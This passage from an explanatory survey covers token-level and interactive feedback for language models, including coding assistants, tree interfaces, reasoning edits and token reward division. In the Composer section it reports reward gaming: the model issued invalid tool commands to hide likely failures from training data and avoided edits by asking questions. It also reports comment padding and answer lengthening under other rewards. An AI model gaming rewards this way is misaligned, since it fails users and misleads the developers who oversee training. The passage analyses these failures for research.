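| Cursor Tab, 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edits, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
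| Copilot next edits, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edits, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Only the April release clearly increased the number of suggestions that programmers used. The reduction in May was deliberate, after complaints about too many suggestions.

Unlike Cursor, GitHub doesn't describe using acceptances as the reward for this model. A large reasoning model grades the suggestions during training, and GitHub uses how often users accept or hide suggestions to help decide which version to release. Nearly thirty candidates failed to replace the May model before the November one succeeded.

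GitHub first trained a model on finished code changes, and it performed worse than a model without the special training. It tended not to edit unfinished code and often suggested nothing. Finished changes don't show the order in which a programmer made her edits, the edits she abandoned or the moments when she wanted none. GitHub had to record volunteers' editing sessions to get that information, which is also missing from a translator's finished post-edit.

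Acceptance rates can also mislead. According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which can favour many short, simple suggestions. Programmers also delete some of the code they accept. GitHub therefore began to track how many accepted characters remain in the code, and reports a 20% increase in that number for a newer model. Rewarding length led an early version trained with reinforcement learning to pad its completions with comments, so the developers had to add a penalty for unnecessary ones.

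### From completions to an agent's edits

Cursor has since extended its method to Composer, a model that carries out programming tasks and edits files itself. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release a new version about every five hours, after automatic tests for serious regressions. The rewards come from users' reactions to the model's work. In a comparison on live traffic, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These changes are small, and the new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users regardless of the quality of its edits.

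Training also exposed two gaps in the reward. The developers had been discarding any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, such as one for reading a file. Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which removed those failures from the data. The developers then counted such commands as failures. Later, Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the developers changed the reward. A reward of zero for doing nothing keeps bad suggestions off the screen in Cursor Tab, but the same arrangement can reward an agent for not doing the job it was given.

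Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the results, because users notice when their work isn't done. That holds only if users' dissatisfaction affects the reward, and in both cases it didn't. Jackson and colleagues also expect agents to work for hours before the user returns, so the user will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. That judgment may be clearer, but training will again require working out which of many thousands of tokens led to it.

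## Choosing branches and editing reasoning during generation

Code editors usually show one suggestion at a time. Some experimental tools show several and let users pick which one the model continues from. Others let users rewrite a faulty step in the model's reasoning and ask for a new answer. Both give users more control than marking a finished text does, but also more to read.

### A tree of possible continuations

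generAItor, a tool that Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues (2024) built for language researchers and curious amateurs, draws the alternatives as a tree. It uses beam search, a procedure that keeps several unfinished texts going at once. With a beam width of 3, the program looks at every way to extend the three texts by one token, keeps the three most probable results and repeats. Since the probabilities multiply, an early leader can fall behind. If one branch opens with a token of probability 0.6 but its best continuation has only 0.3, it drops to 0.18. A rival that starts at 0.4 and continues at 0.7 overtakes it with 0.28.

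Most programs that use beam search show only the highest-scoring text. generAItor shows the whole tree, including the abandoned branches, and labels each connection with the probability of the next token. Dotted lines indicate when the text is repeating itself. The user can open a menu at any token to rewrite it, delete it and everything after it, have the model continue from there, or ask for replacements from a database of related concepts.

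Spinner and colleagues demonstrate this with a journalist who uses GPT-2 to write about the United States. The most probable branch loops through "a nation of immigrants, of immigrants, of immigrants", so he picks the second most probable, which continues with "from all over the globe". Later the model writes that the country has 1.5 million people. He changes this to 331 million and adds the size of the economy, and the model then calls America the largest economy in the world.

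These choices correct only the current text unless the user selects another command, which trains the model on everything from the start of the tree to the chosen token. The tree contains both a rejected and a preferred token after the same prefix, but this command only teaches the model to imitate the accepted text. It doesn't use the rejected branch, and it gives the word the user chose no more weight than the words she didn't consider.

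A few training steps can have a large effect. GPT-2 originally gave "deaf" a probability of 0.000012 after "After you've watched this movie you'll be", which made it the 1,964th most likely token. Four steps on that sentence raised the probability to 0.315 and made "deaf" the most likely token. (The paper gives the probability after two steps as 0.0008 in one place and 0.01 in another.) In a sentence about the American bullfrog, two steps raised the probability of the target word from 0.05 to 0.83. Spinner and colleagues warn of overfitting in such cases, though they didn't see the model get worse in other contexts. The user can go back to a saved version of the model.

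They then trained GPT-2 on up to 2,000 film reviews, and its predictions of other reviews tended to improve. This shows that a small amount of text can adapt the model to a subject. However, the reviews already existed, so the test doesn't show whether training on a user's choices in the tree would adapt the model to her preferences.

### What users thought of the tree

Six people without a background in language models tried the journalist's task for 15 to 25 minutes, working alongside a researcher. They all found the program easy to use, and the tree helped them notice repetition and remove it quickly. But they complained about the manual effort. Some suggested generating a sentence at a time or showing whole sentences in the tree instead of tokens. One said the model was "working against him" as he tried to steer it. Spinner and colleagues built the training command to deal with that complaint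 but didn't show it to these participants.

Four linguists used the tool to compare a model's answers to slightly different prompts. One pointed out that the tree is misleading when many tokens are about equally likely. If a hundred words each have a probability of 1%, a tree with three branches leaves out 97% of the possibilities, and the user may think she has seen the main ones.

Loom, a writing program that its pseudonymous author Janus released in 2021, uses longer branches. Janus describes it as an experimental tree-based interface for writing with GPT-3. The user asks for several continuations, reads them, and continues from the one she likes. The others stay in the tree, so she can return to them. She can also edit and bookmark text in any branch. Janus's description of the tool isn't evidence that people write better with it.

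What a model could learn from a choice depends on the length of the branches. Picking one of four passages carries at most 2 bits of information, and if each passage is 50 tokens long, the choice doesn't show which words led to it. The choice is still more precise feedback than a preference between two separate answers, because the branches share a prefix and only the text after the fork can explain the choice.

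Longer branches also let the user see where a token leads before she decides. She can compare the continuations by eye to roughly estimate a token's credit, though she usually sees only one continuation of each token instead of an average over many. A translator who has to accept or reject the next word right away can't make this comparison.

### Six words at once or two at a time

A user willing to supply only a few words could put them all in the prompt or save some until she has seen a draft. *Interactive Text Generation* (Faltings, Galley and colleagues, 2023) tested which works better. A program played the user. It had a target sentence, taken from a summary of a news article, and could insert, delete or replace six words in total. It made all six edits at the start, three in each of two rounds, or two in each of three rounds. The model revised the draft after each round.

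In one published example, the target sentence is about the Large Hadron Collider starting again after a two-year shutdown. The simulated user first supplied only "(LHC)", and the model wrote about a space telescope. The user added "The Large", then "two-year shutdown", and finally "Hadron Collider". In the last draft, the Large Hadron Collider "will end a two-year shutdown", which is close to the target.

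Unlike a standard language model, this model could change any word in the draft. It learned by practising with the simulated user, at first mostly on drafts from an expert program that knew the target, then increasingly on its own drafts.

Spreading the six edits over three rounds raised BLEU, which measures word overlap with the target here, by about 7 points, and two other automatic scores by 4 and 5. Crowd workers then compared the results for 1,000 sentences, with five people judging each pair:

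| Preferred version | Closer in meaning to the target | Better written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two edits in each of three rounds | 53.5% | 40.9% |
| Six edits at once | 36.9% | 44.0% |
| No preference | 9.6% | 15.1% |

The later edits help because the user doesn't waste them on words the model can guess. Once she has typed "NASA", for instance, the model may add "spacecraft" by itself. Faltings and colleagues suggest that the slight loss of fluency may come from the repeated rewriting.

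The two versions involve equal effort only if effort means the number of words edited. A real user would also have to read two intermediate drafts and work out what each one still lacked. The simulated user did this instantly and was good at choosing informative words. When Faltings and colleagues made it edit neighbouring words instead, in a test with twelve edits, one of the automatic scores fell from 0.75 to 0.69. A neighbouring word can add little information, as "Obama" does after "Barack". Real users don't always know which words a model can predict, so they would probably gain less from the extra rounds.

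### Editing a faulty step in the reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one wrong step can make everything after it wrong. Users usually point out the mistake in their next message, but the model may apologize and then repeat it. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets users edit the reasoning directly, as they would a shared document.

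Their main example is a physics problem about two objects, A and B, which weigh 10 and 6 newtons and hang from a string over pulleys. The model assumed that neither was accelerating. That gave it two different values for the tension in the string, 10 and 6, so it took the average and answered 8. The user deleted the later steps and wrote that A pulls B along, that both have the same acceleration, and that the net force of 4 newtons is divided between them according to their mass. (The right tension is 7.5 newtons.)

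A program compares the two versions, finds the edit and treats the text around it differently:

| Part of the response | What the program does | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the edit | Removes filler phrases and hides the numbers | To save space and keep the model from repeating its old calculation |
| The edit | Encloses it in markers such as double asterisks | To draw the model's attention to it |
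| After the edit | Deletes it, except for headings | To remove conclusions based on the mistake |

In the physics example, "Weight of A: 10 N" became an instruction to get the weight of A. A second language model then rewrites the result as a short set of hints. The program appends these to the original question and sends both to the first model as a new prompt. In the example, that model solved the problem on its next attempt. Zhou and colleagues say that the user gave no computational hints, but her edit contained both the net force and the rule for dividing it.

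Here the model receives the correction as advice and starts its answer again, so the user has no live control over tokens and the model can fail to follow the correction. In interactive translation, the corrected word is certain to be in the final text. The second model may also change the correction when rewriting it. Zhou and colleagues checked 617 rewritten edits with GPT-4o, which judged that 79 (13%) didn't faithfully preserve what the user meant. The model made the intended correction in 70% of those cases and in 89% of the others.

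Zhou and colleagues don't simply let the model continue because, they argue, if the new prompt is too similar to the old text, the model will probably write the same wrong ending again. In an appendix, they show that putting a model's own words back into its prompt unchanged doesn't affect the probabilities of what comes next. But a correction changes the prefix, so the proof doesn't show that continuing straight from the corrected step would fail. Their tests of the method's components don't include that option, which would have been the most informative comparison.

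### The claims of 25% and 40%

The experiments compare editing the model's reasoning with correcting it by chat message. The table shows the percentage of questions the model had answered correctly, with sound reasoning, after one round of correction and after up to four rounds. ScienceQA is a set of fairly easy science questions, Gaokao-MM comes from Chinese university entrance exams, and STEM20K is a new set of 20,000 harder questions.

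| Questions | No correction | One round, chat | One round, editing | Four rounds, chat | Four rounds, editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceQA | 89.12 | 94.31 | 97.10 | 98.05 | 99.05 |
| Gaokao-MM | 67.96 | 80.76 | 86.98 | 88.85 | 93.42 |
| STEM20K | 54.15 | 65.18 | 74.89 | 80.35 | 86.69 |

Editing did better than chat in every comparison. Among the STEM20K questions that the model first got wrong, one round of editing fixed 45% and one round of chat fixed 24%. After four rounds, editing had fixed 71% and chat 57%, so additional rounds narrowed the gap.

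The paper's headline improvement of over 25% is an average relative gain in the success of corrections. Zhou and colleagues mainly measure this with the correction rate, the share of attempts in which the model followed the guidance and got the targeted step right. The rate rose from 48.6% to 71.2% for chemistry questions, an increase of 22.6 percentage points, or 46% in relative terms. It rose from 70.9% to 83.5% for Claude 3.7, but only from 68.4% to 70.1% for the smallest model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. The paper's introduction also describes the result as over 25% higher accuracy, but the table above shows gains of 3 to 10 percentage points after one round.

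The token saving of about 40% depends on the baseline. Each new chat message included the entire uncompressed conversation so far, while the edited prompt started a fresh session. A chat program that shortened its history would have narrowed the gap. The figure also excludes questions that the model never got right, on which a user may spend the most tokens.

Deep Interaction had almost no advantage over another method that lets the user intervene during the reasoning. It was 0.1 points behind after four rounds, and after five it scored 96.8% to the other method's 96.1%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from intervening at a particular step, whatever happens to the text afterwards.

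### Who made the corrections

Zhou and colleagues first tested 400 problems by hand, but a language model called QAgent made most of the corrections in the large experiments. QAgent compared the model's reasoning with the reference solution to each question, explained what was wrong and decided when the answer was right. These results therefore show how well a model responds to a corrector that has the reference solution.

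QAgent was a fairly reliable judge. People reviewed 100 questions in each of four subjects and confirmed 189 errors, of which QAgent had caught 177. People also checked all the ScienceQA answers.

The evidence that QAgent corrects as people do is weaker. Students from highly ranked universities worked on 200 problems that the model had first got wrong. With their corrections, the model solved 10 within one round, 58 within two, 112 within three and 172 within four. With QAgent's corrections, it solved 0, 50, 100 and 150. Zhou and colleagues consider these results close. But QAgent's totals rise by exactly 50 each round after the first, so the researchers may have selected the problems by how many rounds QAgent needed, which would make the comparison hard to interpret. The totals also don't show whether the students and QAgent corrected the same steps.

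Even with an answer key, a corrector can misdiagnose a mistake. Another of the paper's examples asks about a graph of voltage against current for two batteries. The steeper line belongs to the battery with the higher internal resistance. The model had this rule right but misread which line was steeper. After a first hint failed, the corrector wrote in the chat that a steeper line means *lower* resistance, which is false. The model used the false rule with its misreading and reached the right multiple-choice answer, so a check of the final answer alone would have counted this as a successful correction.

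Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their method. If the user's edit is wrong, the model may follow it and invent reasons to support it. They recommend the method mainly for people who know the subject well enough to find at least part of the error. The method also needs a model that shows its reasoning.

### A stronger model that replaces single tokens

Deep Interaction replaces a step and rewrites the text around it. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes much less text by correcting single tokens, though a model makes the corrections instead of a user. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote solutions to mathematics problems while a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters checked every position. Where their predictions differed strongly, the larger model chose the next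 token, and then the smaller one continued writing.

The score for disagreement at position $t$ is

$$s_t = -\sum_{v} p_{\text{small}}(v \mid \text{prefix}) \, \log p_{\text{large}}(v \mid \text{prefix})$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The score is high when the small model favours tokens that the large one considers unlikely. Suppose the small model gives "So" a probability of 0.7 and "Wait" 0.3, while the large one gives them 0.01 and 0.9. The score is then about 3.3. If both models gave one token 0.9 and another 0.1, it would be about 0.3. The large model takes over only if the score passes a fixed threshold and is also well above the average for the previous 64 tokens.

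The table gives results averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem. The third column shows the share of attempts that were correct, and the last shows the share of problems with at least one correct attempt.

| Who writes the solution | Tokens replaced | Correct attempts | At least one of eight correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model alone | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
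| Replacements at random positions | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| Replacements only at the beginning | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| Replacements where the models disagree | about 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| Replacements where the models disagree | about 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| Small model after reasoning training | – | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| Large model alone | – | 78.1% | 87.3% |

Replacing about 4% of the tokens more than doubled the share of correct attempts, and replacing 13% quadrupled it. Well-chosen replacements did slightly better than six times as many at random positions, so it clearly matters which tokens are replaced. Most studies of human marks lack this comparison with random positions. Replacements also rarely did harm. With 13% replaced, 152 of 400 problems went from no correct attempt to at least one, and only 3 went from at least one to none.

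The effect also appeared with two Llama-based models of about 8 billion parameters, where replacing 20% of the tokens raised the share of correct attempts from 4.6% to 55.4%. The stronger model alone reached 64.8%. On 50 graduate-level science questions, where the Qwen models had to rely more on knowledge, replacing 5% of the tokens raised the small model's score from 22.5% to 37.1%, still far below the large model's 63.2%.

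### Why a person couldn't do the same

The large model acts as an ideal corrector because it compares the small model's probabilities with its own at every position and always has a better-informed token to offer. A person sees only the words, and many of the tokens that the large model replaced weren't visibly wrong.

In one example, team B "scores 4 times the number of goals it scored in the first half" of a football match, and the small model by itself lost track of which team the sentence meant. In the guided version, the large model supplied words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", and the small model then reread the sentence and solved the problem. The researchers roughly classified the tokens and found that a third of those replaced were words like these or planning words such as "first" and "check", compared with about 2% of all the tokens they classified. An early choice like this can matter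 more than a visible error later on, but few people looking for errors would stop a model because it had not written "Wait".

There would also be too many interventions. Replacing 4% of the tokens in a 5,000-token solution means 200 replacements, which would take ten minutes at three seconds each, not counting the time to read the text or think about the mathematics. Replacing 13% would mean 650. In one of DeepSeek-R1's 23,000-token solutions, 4% is 920 replacements.

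The system could make the search easier by pausing where the model is unsure, as some interactive translation systems do. Shen and colleagues tried a version that used the large model only when the small model's probabilities were spread over many tokens. With about 8% of the tokens replaced, 65.8% of attempts were correct, a higher share than the main method achieved with 13% replaced. So a system can find useful places to intervene without consulting a stronger model at every step. But the large model still supplied the tokens, and 8% of a long solution is far more than most people would want to type.

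The large model in this experiment could change only one token at a time, but a person can write a whole sentence explaining an idea that the model being corrected has missed. One good sentence about the acceleration of two objects may replace many single-token corrections. This suggests that people should intervene rarely and say more each time. Participants in the generAItor study also wanted this when they asked for sentences instead of tokens.

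None of these studies measured whether people can find the decisive token while a model is writing. The closest evidence is about editing finished reasoning. In a small user study, Zhou and colleagues found that editing took 14.2 units of time, compared with 19.7 for correcting by chat, and that users were more satisfied with editing (7.6 against 6.0 overall). The researchers don't specify the unit of time or the number of participants. In their test with students, people who knew the subject could usually steer the model to a right answer, but they needed several attempts, even though they could read the complete reasoning before editing it.

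## What token marks can say about the quality of a whole text

The most serious objection to token marks is that what would make a text better can be quite different from what looks wrong in it, as the missing "Wait" in the experiment by Shen and colleagues illustrates. People care whether a text is complete, consistent and well organized, and those qualities don't seem to belong to any particular word.

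In 2020, the blogger answered that GPT-3 wrote well after only next-token training. A better answer is the mathematical result that any reward for a whole text can be divided exactly among its tokens. It's much less clear that people can supply the resulting scores.

### Dividing one reward among the tokens

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from a reference model (the language model before preference training) and a penalty of strength $b$ for drifting away from it. In their framework, the value of a prefix is

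$$V(\text{prefix}) = b \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{R/b}\big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the finished text, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the ways the reference model might continue. $V$ is a kind of average that favours the better endings, because training will make them more likely. A smaller $b$ allows a bigger change in how likely they are. For example, if a prefix leads to rewards of 2 and −2 with equal odds, the plain average is 0, but $V$ is 1.325 when $b = 1$.

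A token's score is the value after it minus the value before it. A finished text has no continuations, so its value is just $R$. When we add up the scores, every value in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

$$\sum_t \text{score}_t = R - V(\text{start})$$

Since $V(\text{start})$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, the summed scores rank the answers in the same order as the whole-text rewards do. Wu and colleagues used the same cancellation to turn a toxicity score into rewards for sentences.

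Suppose a text has only two tokens. The first is A or B, the second is c or d, and the reference model gives each option a probability of one half. A could open an explanation with a dictionary definition, and B with an analogy that may turn out brilliant or misleading. With $b = 1$, the value is 0.868 at the start, 0 after A and 1.325 after B.

| Text | Reward | Score of first token | Score of second token | Sum |
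| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ac | 0 | −0.868 | 0 | −0.868 |
| Ad | 0 | −0.868 | 0 | −0.868 |
| Bc | 2 | +0.457 | +0.675 | +1.132 |
| Bd | −2 | +0.457 | −3.325 | −2.868 |

Each sum is the reward minus 0.868.

Other ways of dividing the reward among tokens would also work. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding extra rewards along the way, known as reward shaping, doesn't change the best strategy if the extra reward at each step is the change in some function of the current state. Rafailov and colleagues build on this proof. Ordinary RLHF puts the whole reward on the last token, and in theory it leads to the same ideal model as the scores in the table.

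What is special about these particular scores is that each corresponds to a definite change in probability:

$$\text{score}_t = b \log \frac{p_{\text{ideal}}(y_t \mid \text{prefix})}{p_{\text{reference}}(y_t \mid \text{prefix})}$$

In the example, the ideal model lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.21 and the probability of d after B from 0.5 to 0.018. DPO trains a model towards these ratios of new to old probability using only preferences between whole texts, so we can read an estimated score for every token from the trained model.

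Rafailov and colleagues did this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on preferences between summaries. One summary described a job applicant who had asked for $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The model gave both changes low scores and scored the other words about the same as before. This is encouraging, but an example like this doesn't measure how reliably the model finds errors. The researchers also chose the errors themselves and put them where any reader of the original post could see them.

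### A fault can appear long after its cause

A reader of "Ac" finds nothing to mark, because the definition is correct and the rest is harmless. Yet A has a score of −0.868, because choosing it ruled out the best text. In "Bd" she would mark d and perhaps also B, although B has a positive score because opening with an analogy was a good choice and the fault lay in the next token.

Suppose she marks d whenever it follows B, and training removes it completely. The average reward rises from 0 to 1, because the model now writes "Bc" half the time. The ideal model for $b = 1$ would average 1.52, since it would also open with B 79% of the time. Marking visible faults therefore achieves about two thirds of the possible gain in this example. The rest comes from opening with A less often, but A looks wrong only to someone who knows the alternative. A comparison shows people both options, and under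 the Bradley-Terry assumption they would prefer "Bc" to "Ac" 88% of the time.

How much blame A deserves also depends on $b$:

| Token | Very large $b$ | $b = 1$ | $b$ close to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | −0.868 | −2 |
| B | 0 | +0.457 | 0 |
| c after B | +2 | +0.675 | 0 |
| d after B | −2 | −3.325 | −4 |

When $b$ is very large, the model can hardly change, so $V$ becomes the plain average reward of what it writes now. A then loses no points, because the model spoils the analogy half the time and both openings average 0. When $b$ is close to 0, $V$ becomes the best reward still reachable, and A loses the full 2 points. A token therefore has an exact score only after someone has decided what to compare it with.

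In other cases, readers do see a fault, but its cause is earlier in the text. The first two lines of a limerick have to rhyme. If a model ends the first line with "orange", the reader notices nothing wrong until the second line ends with "table", so she marks "table". Training then makes "table" less likely after that prefix and other words more likely, but hardly any of them rhyme with "orange" either. An exact division of the blame would assign most of it to "orange", because that word nearly eliminated the chance of a good limerick and "table" reduced it only a little further.

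Zhang and colleagues worried about rewarding off-trajectory tokens, which follow a mistake. The problem here is the opposite, because the reader penalizes a word that had little chance of being right. Correcting the finished text would help only if she also rewrote the first line.

### Whether people judge a step or an improvement

A bad mark on a word could mean that the word is bad in itself, worse than what the model usually writes, or worse than the best alternative. Researchers who train robots and simulated animals with human praise and criticism have studied a similar question. TAMER, an early method by Knox and Stone, assumes that a person's opinion of a step doesn't depend on how the learner currently behaves.

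*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption with a virtual dog. Online workers had to teach it to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones, and they rated every step from −50 to 50. Depending on the group, the dog's first two runs were bad (straight through the green), alright (a detour around it) or good (the shortest permitted route). On the third run, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared how the groups rated its first step.

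| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticized it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that such feedback resembles the advantage, which compares an action with the learner's usual behaviour. In the two-token example, the advantage corresponds to the column for a very large $b$. Knox and colleagues have since studied another model, in which people judge behaviour by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best available option. Regret corresponds to $b$ close to 0.

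Neither idea fully explains the dog experiment. If people only compared the dog with its own earlier behavior, those who had already seen the detour twice should have scored it about 0, but they gave it −18.3. If people only compared the dog with the shortest route, all three groups would have criticized the detour. People apparently reward progress and then lose patience when it stops.

The difference matters in training because if an algorithm treats praise as a reward, the learner may go round in circles to collect more of it, as earlier researchers observed. COACH, a method by MacGlashan and colleagues, instead uses each rating directly as an estimate of the advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the ratings equal the advantage.

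Annotators of text may behave similarly. Someone who has just read ten clumsy drafts may accept a mediocre phrase that she would mark as bad after the model has improved. Marks from early in training would then be too lenient for a later model. But a reader of one finished text knows less about the model's habits than those workers knew about the dog's, so she may compare the text with her own idea of good writing. There seems to be no comparable experiment with marks on text.

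### Token scores from edited preference pairs

If people can't supply the scores, a program might infer them from whole-text preferences. *TLCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) started with a public dataset of conversations in which people had chosen the better of two responses. It used GPT-4 to identify why people had preferred one response and to revise the other with as few changes as possible. A program then labelled tokens negative if GPT-4 had deleted or replaced them, positive if it had added them, and neutral otherwise.

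The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to estimate the probability $D$ that a token is positive, given the text before it. Neutral tokens had a target of 0.5. In reinforcement learning, each token earned

$$r_t = 2D - 1$$

A token that was probably good, with $D = 0.9$, therefore earned 0.8, and one the model had no opinion about earned 0.

They compared several ways of training on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10:

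| Training | MT-Bench score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 3.90 |
| PPO, one reward per response, learned from the edited pairs | 4.21 |
| PPO, one reward per response, learned from the original preferences | 4.68 |
| PPO, each token earns +1, 0 or −1 | 4.89 |
| PPO, each token earns between −1 and 1 | 5.04 |

The second row is a control that uses the same GPT-4 edits as the token rewards but reduces them to one score per response, so GPT-4's rewriting alone doesn't explain the higher scores in the last two rows. Five people also chose the best of four models' answers to 100 prompts. The model with graded token rewards received 45% of the votes, compared with the 25% expected if all four models were equally good.

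Yoon and colleagues' token rewards need not add up to a whole-text reward, as the formula above requires. This became a problem when they removed half of the scale. With only positive rewards, the model wrote longer answers, which earned more of them, and with only negative rewards it wrote shorter ones. The first failure resembles that of the learner that goes in circles for praise. Scores that are changes in $V$ avoid this problem, because extra words that leave $V$ unchanged earn nothing.

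The method also favours local faults. GPT-4 was told to change as little as possible, so it probably usually kept the opening of the worse response and fixed the words that followed, even though it saw the better response and could have noticed that the worse one had started badly. The trained model agreed with GPT-4's labels 81.4% of the time on new examples, but the researchers had no token marks from people to compare it with.

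### Reward models that score every prefix

Nikulkov's 2026 method, temporally coherent reward modelling, trains on ordinary preference pairs, without edits or marks. Its token scores add up to the score for the whole text. Nikulkov adds two terms to the usual loss to make the outputs before the last token meaningful. One penalizes the squared difference between the output at each token and the final output, and the other the squared difference between neighbouring outputs.

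Because the loss uses squared differences, it pushes the output at each prefix towards the average final score of the texts that begin that way. If half of the texts that begin with B end up at 2 and the other half at −2, the guess with the smallest average squared error is their mean, 0. A token's score is the change in the output when that token is added. The outputs are plain averages, as in the column for a very large $b$, so a perfectly trained model of this kind would give A a score of 0, which doesn't reflect the missed opportunity.

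Visible errors are easier to detect. One response to a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers had 10 in place of 8. The output value fell sharply at the 10, then partly recovered over the later numbers, which were correct. Another response listed the ten numbers correctly but added an eleventh, and the output value fell when the list ran past ten.

Nikulkov also tested whether the scores could locate the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on whether final answers were right scored an average F1 of 44.9 out of 100. The best earlier method using the same kind of training data scored 43.2, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on labels for individual steps scored 73.5. A model trained with Nikulkov's method on general preferences instead of mathematics scored 23.7. Judgments of whole texts therefore contain information about where the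 errors are, but labels for individual steps can provide far more.

The finer scores didn't improve the language model. Nikulkov used them to replace or initialize PPO's prediction model, but the reward itself still arrived at the last token. In one version, another language model preferred the resulting answers 33.7% of the time and those from ordinary PPO 34.3%. A second version reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with similar scores from a separate reward model. We would expect something like this from the 1999 result, because dividing a reward differently can make learning more efficient without changing what the best model would do.

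### Five hard cases

Most of the faults in the examples so far are in a single word or number. The following kinds of fault are harder to mark, for different reasons.

**Omission.** Someone asks which Nobel Prizes Marie Curie won, and the model answers, "She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903." Every word is right, but the 1911 prize in chemistry is missing. The annotators in the TED study had no way to mark an omission. An exact division still assigns it to a token, the special end-of-text token that the model chose to end its answer.

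Suppose a complete answer gets a reward of 2 and an incomplete one gets 0. If the model would go on to add the second prize 70% of the time, the average reward before it stops is 1.4, and stopping lowers it to 0. If it would add the prize only 5% of the time, stopping lowers the average by just 0.1, because most of the drop came earlier, as the omission gradually became more likely. Nikulkov saw both patterns. The outputs for worse answers dropped quickly at first, which he attributes to wrong information, and then more slowly as the right information failed to appear. There was often another jump at the end-of-text token.

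An interface could therefore let people mark the end of an answer as premature. Training on that mark would teach the model not to stop there, but not what to add.

**Contradiction.** A travel guide gives a museum's opening time as nine, and two paragraphs later as ten. If the annotator knows the opening time, she can mark the wrong one. If she doesn't, or if the text is fiction, either time could be changed. Training works better if she marks the second, because the model can then learn from the earlier text that "ten" is wrong after "nine". Marking "nine" would penalize a word that contradicts nothing before it. Two annotators who notice the same contradiction may mark different passages, which lowers their agreement score even though they found the same problem.

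**Repetition** is the easiest of the five. If a hotel description mentions the nearby beach twice, only the second mention is a fault. Welleck and colleagues' programs could mark repeated words without human help, and in one example from Yoon and colleagues, the token rewards were positive for a sentence and negative for the repetitive text that followed.

When a text is in the wrong order, it can be hard to tell which word to mark. Suppose an instruction reads, "Drill the hole. Before drilling, check the wall for cables." The warning is good advice but comes too late, so an annotator will probably mark it as misplaced. But once the model had written "Drill the hole", adding the warning was the best thing it could do, and penalizing the warning may teach it to leave the warning out. The word to mark is "Drill", because the check should have come first. In a badly ordered essay, the annotator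 would have to work out at which paragraph the model should have turned to something else, and how well it might still have recovered after that.

**Joint harm.** A doctor's anonymous case report includes the patient's age (43), his job (firefighter) and the size of his village (300 people). Each detail is harmless alone, but together they identify him. Suppose the reward is −10 if all three appear and 0 otherwise, and the model includes each detail with a probability of one half. The average reward is −1.25 at the start, −2.5 after the first detail, −5 after the second and −10 after the third. Each detail's score is the change in average reward, so the three score −1.25, −2.5 and −5. The last detail gets the largest penalty, although removing any one of them would keep the patient anonymous.

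When three details in a report are harmful only in combination, a fixed penalty per detail can't capture the harm, because it would also punish a report with only one of them. Marks can capture it if the annotator marks the third detail only when the other two are already there, and if training uses the whole prefix. Adding up penalties can also overstate harm. Kocmi and colleagues describe a German translation in which "entered" became a verb for typing something in. The wrong verb also required the wrong auxiliary, so the annotator marked both words, and the sum of penalties counted one mistake twice.

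Exact scores exist in all five cases, but a person would need to imagine how the model might have continued from each point, which is much harder than noticing that something is wrong.

### Adding one score after the marks

One remedy is to collect a judgement of the whole text along with the marks. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), which Kocmi and colleagues designed for translations, annotators highlight each error and label it minor or major, without choosing a category. They use a special tag for missing content. They then rate the whole passage from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible, so they can account for overlapping errors and for the number of errors relative to the passage's length.

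Like Wu and colleagues' completeness reward, the tag treats missing content separately. It lets annotators mark an omission when there is no word to click on, but on its own it doesn't identify what is missing. In one published example, a German translation left out a speaker's name, and the annotator marked the omission but still gave the passage a score of 86.

Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on output from 12 English–German translation systems and on a human translation, using two separate groups of annotators. The second group marked more than twice as many errors per passage as the first (1.00 against 0.45), but its average rating was slightly higher (84.5 against 81.8). The groups evidently disagreed about what deserved a mark, and this hardly affected how they rated whole passages.

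They then compared scores based on the annotators' ratings with scores based on the marks alone, calculated by adding up the usual MQM penalties. The table shows how closely each agreed with the much more thorough MQM annotations from the original competition. Higher figures mean closer agreement.

| Group | Rating of the whole passage | Sum of penalties for the marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.227 | 0.170 |
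| Second | 0.250 | 0.236 |

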